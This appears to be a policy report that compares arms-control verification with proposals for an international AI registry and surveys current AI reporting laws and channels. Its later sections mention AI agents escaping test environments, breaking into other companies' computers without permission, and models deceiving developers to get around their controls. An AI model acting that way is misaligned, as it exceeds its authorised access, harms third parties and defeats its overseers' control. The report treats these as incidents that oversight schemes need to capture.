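The OPCW inspectors' main achievement was verifying the destruction of all the chemical agents that eight members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes in total, ending with the last American munitions in July 2023. Biological declarations have no comparable verification. If a government declares that it has destroyed its anthrax, other governments have no means of confirming it.

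However, the inspectors mostly checked what states chose to declare. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared its stocks, which inspectors began to verify. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government found mustard gas and several hundred shells that he had not declared. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies involvement.

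The treaty addresses undeclared sites by letting any member demand a challenge inspection of another. Wasil and colleagues note that the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification and that the suspected state may not refuse it. Yet no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Formally accusing another government has diplomatic consequences, and an inspection that finds nothing may make a guilty state look innocent.

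### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International teams had removed them all by mid-2014, during a civil war, and the OPCW later verified their destruction. This was a success, since the chemicals could have killed many people, but it took a military threat for Syria to declare them.

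The declaration was also false. Inspectors took samples at a military research centre and found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared there. Syria's explanations didn't fit the evidence, so the inspectors asked again. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the inspectors had raised were still open. The OPCW has since said that more than 100 other sites may have been involved in the programme.

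Meanwhile the attacks continued. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, and two former inspectors publicly disputed the organisation's earlier work on the case. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Wasil and colleagues attribute the lack of further consequences largely to Russia's diplomatic protection and Security Council vetoes.

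Inspectors therefore did not stop Syria from deceiving other treaty members, as the Soviet Union had done under the BWC, which had no inspectors. But within a few years the OPCW could say, based on laboratory evidence, that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and list the questions that remained. The BWC's members had no such list for the Soviet Union. They learned what they knew from defectors and could not show it to everyone else.

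Comparing chemical and biological weapons does not isolate the effect of inspections. A chemical arsenal fills warehouses, while a biological programme can regrow its stocks from a few vials, so inspectors with the same powers would probably find less when looking for biological weapons. A cleaner comparison is between one agency's results before and after it received stronger powers over the same materials.

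### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use. Until the 1990s, each state declared its nuclear material and inspectors measured it at agreed points. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information that would have justified one, and it didn't look for undeclared sites.

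Iraq took advantage of this. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, measured the declared fuel and found none missing. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors' reports were accurate, but anyone who took them as evidence that Iraq had no weapons programme was misled.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq first declared that it had no enrichment programme. In June, inspectors acting on intelligence chased a convoy of lorries and photographed the equipment on board while guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

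Iraq denied to UN inspectors for four years that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors asked foreign suppliers for their sales records and learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, which needed only a tiny fraction of that amount. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the programme, defected in August.

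Iraq's purchases of growth medium are the best historical example of the two-sided reporting proposed for AI. Sellers' records exposed what Iraq had left out of its declarations, but Iraq explained the gap only after years of pressure from inspectors who could visit its laboratories, backed by economic sanctions.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything stated is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. In Iraq, the old safeguards system had verified only correctness. A test of an AI registry's accuracy covers both correctness and completeness.

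In 1992, inspectors detected a false declaration by North Korea from physical evidence, without needing a defector. North Korea had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on a single occasion. The IAEA analysed the composition of samples from the plant, which indicated that the country had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors couldn't establish how much plutonium was missing.

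In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The protocol widens what the state declares and where inspectors may go.

| | Earlier safeguards | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and activities declared | Mainly nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment |
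| Buildings on a nuclear site | Those with nuclear material or a role in handling it | Every building |
| Routine access | Agreed points in declared plants | Anywhere on a nuclear site, plus other declared locations |
| Undeclared locations | Special inspection, which a state could obstruct | Access for environmental samples |
| Notice for the new access | Did not apply | 24 hours, or two hours during a visit already under way |

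Environmental samples are swabs of dust that can contain microscopic particles of uranium. They make it much harder to remove evidence of nuclear work from a site. In 2003, Iran kept inspectors out of a workshop in Tehran for months and renovated it before letting them take samples, but the inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium.

The Iranian case also shows the new system's limits. Wasil and colleagues credit an exiled opposition group with exposing Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, before the inspectors knew about them. The protocol is also voluntary, and Iran has applied it only for certain periods and never ratified it. Syria had no such protocol when Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, and the IAEA learned from the United States the following year what the building was.

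These cases suggest that inspectors are better at following up a suspicion than at forming one. Defectors and opposition groups gave outsiders their first real knowledge of the Soviet and Iranian programmes. Inspectors with access could then turn a claim that a government would deny into evidence that other governments could examine. In the main exceptions, North Korea's plutonium and Iraq's growth medium, inspectors had something to compare with the declaration. An AI registry without inspection powers could receive a similar tip from a former employee, but its operator could only ask the company or state for an explanation.

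### From Helsinki to Stockholm

Supporters of starting modestly argue that a registry without inspection powers may make inspection acceptable later, once governments are used to reporting. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI helped to organise, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) argue that confidence-building measures can "start small" and grow into formal rules. They consider this especially useful when governments don't trust each other.

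A large group of states has once moved from declarations alone to accepting inspection. In 1975, at Helsinki, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to announce their large military exercises in Europe in advance, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion. They accepted inspection in Stockholm in 1986.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
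| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep along the western border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory from 17,000 troops for most exercises |
| Inspection | None | On demand, up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal |

The first agreement contributed to the second. By the 1980s diplomats had a shared vocabulary for counting troops and a record of what had gone wrong. In 1981, for example, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise called Zapad-81 but left out how many soldiers would take part, so Western governments could point to a specific promise that Moscow had not kept. In 1983 the participants agreed to hold the Stockholm conference, with a mandate that required adequate verification of any new measures.

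Soviet leaders, however, had long regarded inspection as legalised spying, and eleven years of notifications didn't change their view. Gorbachev changed the policy after he took power in 1985. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspection on its territory. American inspectors watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk a year later. The reporting system made the new policy quick to put into practice, but it probably didn't cause the change.

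The progress has not been permanent either. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for an exercise in 2017, just below the threshold of 13,000 then in force for compulsory observers, but Western officials thought the true number was several times higher. Developers could treat a compute threshold the same way. New START, a treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces, included full inspection rights, but Wasil and colleagues report that Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023.

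### Forty years of biological declarations

The BWC's members have had much longer to follow the European example. In 1991 they set up a group of experts to study possible verification measures, and in 1994 they created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By 2001 the Ad Hoc Group's chairman had a complete draft that provided for compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected violations, and an organisation to carry them out.

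The United States rejected it that July. Ambassador Donald Mahley objected that it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", as quoted by Wasil and colleagues. The US government also feared for the commercial secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. The first complaint calls for more openness and the second for less, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. The government concluded that in biology no acceptable level of openness would be enough.

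The annual declarations continued, and the members held meetings for the next two decades. The declarations may have made it slightly easier to do without verification, because a government that opposes inspections can cite its returns as proof of openness. But there is little sign that reporting took the place of the verification protocol. The convention had no verification for twelve years before the first declaration, the members negotiated the draft protocol while declarations were arriving every year, and the protocol failed because of American objections to its contents.

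In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to discuss verification again, in a working group on strengthening the convention. By February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), they had reached a clear consensus that their 2027 review conference should establish another working group, on compliance and verification. They disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise to share peaceful technology.

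At the August 2026 session, American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding"; Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), members had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text by the end of the session. But decisions need consensus, and any state can withdraw its provisional agreement if the whole text fails. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on transfers of biological materials and technology among the most contested questions. The last five negotiating days are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

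Even success would only create a group to discuss verification, forty years after the first declarations. The chairman has also worried that anything the 2027 conference starts but does not finish may have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

Nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't grow out of voluntary reporting either. The IAEA had inspectors long before it asked for the wider declarations of the Additional Protocol, and the chemical convention introduced declarations and inspections together. Reporting on military exercises in Europe is the only one of these cases in which inspection followed from reporting alone, and that required a change of Soviet leader. Founders who expect an AI registry to acquire inspectors later should plan for the possibility that it never will.

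### How far AI resembles these cases

Wasil and colleagues conclude that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification. They consider inspection vital to the IAEA and the OPCW, and they blame its absence from the BWC for the failure to detect the Soviet biological weapons programme. Their conclusion is sound for an agreement that limits what states may do. But they chose their five agreements because the technologies resemble AI, and five cases can't show how much of the difference in outcomes is due to inspection. In their account of Iran, inspectors arrived after an opposition group had found the nuclear sites.

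Biology is probably the closest technical comparison to AI. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans almost no equipment outright. It allows biological materials for peaceful purposes, in suitable types and quantities, so a fermenter may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. AI chips are just as ambiguous, and biotechnology companies worry about trade secrets as much as AI developers do.

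The biggest difference between the BWC and an AI registry is that the BWC prohibits what a guilty state would have to declare. An honest Soviet return in 1987 would have admitted a treaty violation. An AI registry would ban nothing, which makes it much more like the Helsinki Final Act, under which armies were free to hold exercises as long as they announced them. The registry would lose that advantage if governments later used its entries to impose limits.

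AI inspectors would also have less physical evidence to find. A nuclear workshop can hold traces of uranium even after a renovation, and a chemical store may stay contaminated for years. A developer can quickly copy a model to another country and erase the original without leaving any physical residue. Inspectors would have to rely on records, computers and staff, so we can't judge from the successes of the IAEA and the OPCW how well AI inspection would work.

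Defectors might be more common in AI, at least in open countries. Employees of American laboratories change jobs often, talk to journalists and can go to court. But even a program that many people know about can stay secret for years. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, and it operated for 16 years before Pasechnik defected. A military AI project in a closed state could be much smaller.

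Wasil and colleagues also recommend sharing the benefits of AI to attract members, as the IAEA does with peaceful nuclear technology. This is reasonable, and poorer countries have asked for something similar in the UN's AI talks. But the BWC's history suggests putting benefit-sharing in a separate agreement. BWC members have spent years arguing over access to biological technology in the same negotiations as verification, and because decisions require consensus, a dispute over export licences can hold up both.

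The gradual approach is also slow. Going from notification to inspection took eleven years, which is fast for arms control but about as long as the whole period from OpenAI's founding to the end of 2026. The biological forms are now 15 years old. If an AI registry's members needed consensus to change a threshold or add a field, its questions would soon be outdated, even if members answered them accurately.

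## AI reporting schemes already in operation

Frontier AI developers already send national and regional authorities some of the reports that an international registry would collect. The European Union, California and China all have reporting laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws carry penalties that no international registry can impose, but each applies only within its own jurisdiction, and officials do not share most of what they learn.

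A few schemes cross borders, but none can compel a company to report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, collects voluntary answers from developers and counts AI incidents reported in the news. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies models partly by the compute used to train them. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly meaning harm that could spread across the European market. The Commission is reviewing this higher threshold.

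Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if its general-purpose AI model meets the criteria for systemic risk. The developer can argue in the same notification that the model should not be classified that way. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. A complete list would be the closest thing anywhere to a public register of frontier models. It would show which models exist, but the law doesn't entitle readers to compute figures or test results. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the number of notifications it has received, so outsiders can't judge how many developers comply.

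Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the other duties. All developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks, protect the models from hackers and report serious incidents. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt them from these duties.

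A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, unredacted access to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also keep each model's technical documentation for ten years after release, but the AI Office sees it only on request. Much of the European system therefore relies on records that companies keep in case officials request them.

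Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign. Meta still has to obey the law, and Paul Weiss warns in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* that companies outside the Code may face more information requests and model evaluations. Developers based outside Europe must appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a model there, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

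### What Brussels has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also interview employees during an investigation. The power to test a model over its developer's objection is a form of inspection, even if no official visits a data centre, so the EU scheme can't show how well a registry without inspection would work.

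The AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of legally binding questions. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

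By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 reports that the replies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq links the group of 30 to copyright and training data. The difference matters for measuring coverage, because a company that explains its copyright policy may have revealed nothing about its strongest model. The Commission did not at first name the companies it had contacted, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified two of them.

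Before these powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before announcing them publicly, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Officials described these briefings as voluntary. Approaching enforcement may have encouraged the companies to brief the Commission, but it is hard to tell because both were about to publish anyway.

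The AI Office has sources other than developers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office has opened a complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. These sources could make it riskier for a developer to file a false report, because an employee or customer may contradict it.

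It is less certain whether the office has enough people to follow up. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts its staff at more than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit. The Commission announced 38 more staff for the office in July. That seems enough for a few dozen frontier models, but the office also has to deal with copyright, chatbots and the largest online platforms.

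Political pressure may limit the office more than its staffing does. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. By mid-October the Commission had asked questions but not announced a fine under the new rules for models.

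The law also has gaps in coverage. It applies to companies that offer models on the European market, so a developer that uses a model only in-house in California or Shenzhen may have no obligations under it. It doesn't cover military systems. Companies also have extra time to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from these documents.

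The law's confidential reports are more relevant to tracking. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. The European rules apply once a model is placed on the market, so California may receive information about unreleased models that EU regulators don't. But the law requires only a summary of risks, so officials might not learn how capable a model is.

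Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office, which keeps the reports out of public records. The office must publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027, so the public has no official count of California's incident reports yet.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the Act. The duties start on 1 January 2027, so the Act has no track record yet. The table compares its incident deadline with California's and with those in the European Code.

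| Event | Scheme | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU Code | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | EU Code | 5 days |
| Death | EU Code | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | EU Code | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident | California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
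| Critical safety incident | New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |

These deadlines are much shorter than the arms Register's 17 months, but they run from the moment a developer learns of the incident or its model's involvement. If a developer doesn't notice that its agents have left a test environment, the reporting period doesn't begin.

The definition of an incident is a bigger problem in California. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers harm from a catastrophic event, defined as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's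 computers but hurt nobody, as in most of the intrusions of summer 2026, the developer might therefore not have to report it.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that identifies further gaps in California's law. Developers don't have to report near misses, and the law has no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. It also has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count, although officials could learn more from a hundred minor escapes with the same cause than from one serious accident.

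California's penalties are also modest, at up to $1 million per violation, while New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, $1 million is 0.002 per cent of sales, whereas a fine at the EU's 3 per cent rate is $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, a developer gained $100 million by hiding a model. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if exposure were certain, but a $1.5 billion fine would if the chance of exposure exceeded about 7 per cent. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the developer's losses in both America and the EU, so the American laws deter more than their fines alone would.

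### A federal duty that lasted fifteen months

The US federal government had a reporting scheme before California did. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department on their training, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. Ansari gives the threshold for clusters as 10²⁰ operations per second and a network speed of 100 gigabits per second.

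As written, the reporting scheme in the 2023 US executive order on AI was close to the registry that researchers have proposed. It covered training before release, and officials could compare developers' figures with separate reports on computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president demand information from companies. The White House said in January 2024 that it had used this power to make developers report.

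President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed requiring quarterly reports four months earlier but never adopted a final rule. There seems to be no public count of the reports the department received.

Ansari argues that the order still set an important precedent because it showed that such reporting was administratively workable, even though nobody had tested it against developers trying to cheat. This is only partly convincing, because the department collected some information for about a year but the regular reporting it planned never began. A few initial reports from cooperative companies are limited evidence that the scheme was workable.

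A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, as happened to this one, but repealing a law takes a legislative vote. If an international registry had relied on the order for its American entries, it would have lost coverage of the United States, the country with the most frontier developers, in one day, without any developer breaking a rule.

### China's filings

China began registering algorithms before the EU or the United States had a comparable rule for AI. Kyrychenko and colleagues list the main rules, which took effect in 2022 and 2023 and cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (software that generates or alters images, sound and text) and generative AI services.

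In China, a provider must file if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. For a recommendation algorithm, it must give the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, details such as the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. A public generative AI service needs a security assessment, and officials test its answers before they accept the filing. A company whose filing fails can't properly launch the service, which is a stronger sanction than most fines.

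China's regulator publishes lists of the generative AI services it has registered, so anyone can see how many filings have succeeded and which companies made them. The Chinese scheme is more open in this respect than the European or Californian ones. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, and the number has since grown.

Foreign readers still learn little about frontier AI from these lists. The assessments concentrate on political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, and entries don't show how much compute a model used or how well it performs at hacking. The lists cover services offered to the public in China, so a small company's customer-service chatbot can be listed while a far stronger model in a laboratory is not. The generative AI rules expressly exclude organisations that develop such technology without offering it to the Chinese public,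 so a military model would also be missing.

### The OECD's questionnaire and its news monitor

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 for developers to report how they follow the code. The questionnaire's seven parts cover topics including risk assessment, security, incident management and research. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't verify them, and companies face no penalty for refusing to take part.

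About twenty organisations answered the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Japanese companies formed the largest national group. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part. Most participants have never trained a frontier model, so the number of answers is a poor guide to coverage, as it was with the UN's military spending reports.

The questionnaire also covers how a company works, and one answer may apply to all of its models. A developer can describe its testing policy accurately without disclosing what the tests found. Most questions are open-ended, so one company can describe its procedures in detail while another states its principles in a paragraph. Readers can use the answers to compare companies' policies, but not to determine which company has the strongest model.

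The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses news reports instead of company submissions. Its software searches coverage from around the world for harm involving AI and for events that could have led to harm. The monitor is quick and public, and a developer can't keep an event out of it by declining to report it. Schwab and colleagues note a sharp increase in its reports since January 2025. The separate AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 the year before.

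Journalists' interest in AI has grown too, so these counts can't show how much more often AI causes harm. They also depend on what reporters can find and publish. Reporters may not learn of a laboratory accident until somebody talks, and in countries with a censored press they may be unable to publish it even then. The OECD has published a common format for incident reports, with 29 criteria, that governments could adopt. This would make national figures easier to add up, but governments would still have to share them.

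### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI that year in Woodside, California. Follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

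The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which can break into many kinds of computer systems, alarmed both governments. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that a wider dialogue would meet by November. The American text uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", but both provide for a "bilateral communication channel", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

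Neither text specifies how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date, no list of incidents that would justify an alert, and no agreed content for such alerts.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consulting firm, suggested an alert whenever an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks and said that any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The channel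 might have carried several messages in the summer of 2026 under Triolo's threshold, and possibly none under Chan's.

Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to handle the alerts. This is a serious difficulty for Washington, which cancelled its own reporting order in 2025. The White House can't promise to tell Beijing promptly about an accident that no federal rule requires a company to report. California's law allows state officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, but those officials may wait up to 15 days to receive one.

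There has been little visible progress since September. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed to set up a direct channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still hadn't explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

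Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* doesn't mention the incident channel, and neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open.

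Relations between the US and China may make it harder to finish. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new restrictions to test the détente. But even rivals have good reason to be truthful when they warn each other about an agent that is still spreading.

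### What developers publish without a law

These schemes can be compared with what companies publish voluntarily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on how many of 100 facts they disclose about their main model and how they built and distributed it. Its 2025 edition covered 13 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

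The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. The range of scores, from 95 for IBM to 14 each for xAI and the image company Midjourney, is more informative. A company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM doesn't compete at the frontier and may have less to protect.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. Training compute also determines which models the European and Californian laws cover, so voluntary publication is weak on a fact a registry particularly needs. Even these scores may slightly overstate how open the companies are, since the researchers invite them to supply information and they know they will be ranked. The Index also measures whether a company has disclosed a fact, so a precise but false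 figure could earn the same credit as a true one.

### The schemes compared

The four tests produce very different results for the schemes, partly because some of them record models and others only incidents.

| Scheme | Coverage | Accuracy | Timeliness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers on the EU market, wherever they are based; no public count of notifications | Officials can test models and fine companies for false answers | Two weeks for models; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the Code | High for released models, low for those used only in-house |
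| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; no public count of incident reports | Small fines; no power to test models | Usually 15 days for incidents; about every three months for risks of in-house use | Useful on in-house models; narrow definition of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | No record before 2027 | Small fines | 72 hours for incidents | Similar to California |
| US order of 2023 | None since January 2025 | Nobody tested it against cheating | Quarterly reports proposed but never introduced | High, with training, security and test results |
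| China's filings | Hundreds of public services; laboratory and military models missing | Officials test generative services before launch | Around the time of launch | Low, because the focus is on content |
| OECD questionnaire | About 20 organisations in the first round; no Chinese developers, Meta or xAI | No verification | Periodic | Company policies, with little on individual models |
| OECD incident monitor | Events that reach the news | Depends on the press | Soon after publication | Incidents only |
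| US–China channel | The two leading AI powers, once it opens | No verification announced | Immediate in principle | Possibly high, but no agreed threshold |
| Transparency Index | 13 companies in 2025 | Scores disclosure, not truth | Yearly | Good questions, with the weakest answers on data and compute |

The EU's scheme best combines accuracy and relevance, but it also has the strongest powers of access. Of the schemes without such powers, California's probably comes closest to what a registry needs, because its reports cover in-house use. The OECD questionnaire has the legal form most like that of a registry without inspection powers, but it has not covered several leading developers.

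### What reaches other governments

Other governments, such as Kenya's or Indonesia's, can see only part of the information these laws produce. They can read the safety frameworks and model reports that California makes developers publish, the European training summaries and the Chinese lists. They have no right to see the notifications sent to the European Commission, the answers to the AI Office's questions or the quarterly summaries sent to California. California's law lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments.

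Most governments can't easily fill the gap with their own laws. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, none legally required the company that built a model to evaluate it. Most duties to report incidents came from older laws for banks, online platforms and similar businesses, so they applied to the businesses that used a model, which may know little about what went wrong inside it. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the more demanding rules for developers, but neither can license or tax a developer based in San Francisco.

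European law may still help other countries indirectly. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's argument that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would be too expensive, so everyone benefits from the European standard. They also cite Christoph's objection that a company can sell the same model everywhere but supply the full paperwork only in Europe. Both can be right, since safeguards built into a model apply wherever it is sold, but other countries don't automatically get the reports a registry needs.

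The simplest remedy would be to let developers send an international registry copies of what they already file with the EU or California. The Arms Trade Treaty's tick-box works similarly, and it probably helped states report more. Sending copies would add very little work, but governments would have to change their confidentiality rules and developers would have to trust the registry's security.

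A registry could not combine the copies without further work. Gomez and colleagues found that California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in European law, and the two systems' thresholds for covering a model differ by a factor of ten. The registry could accept both forms and ask a few extra questions, such as what range the model's compute falls in, when the model was first used in-house, and whether an agent entered a computer system without permission.

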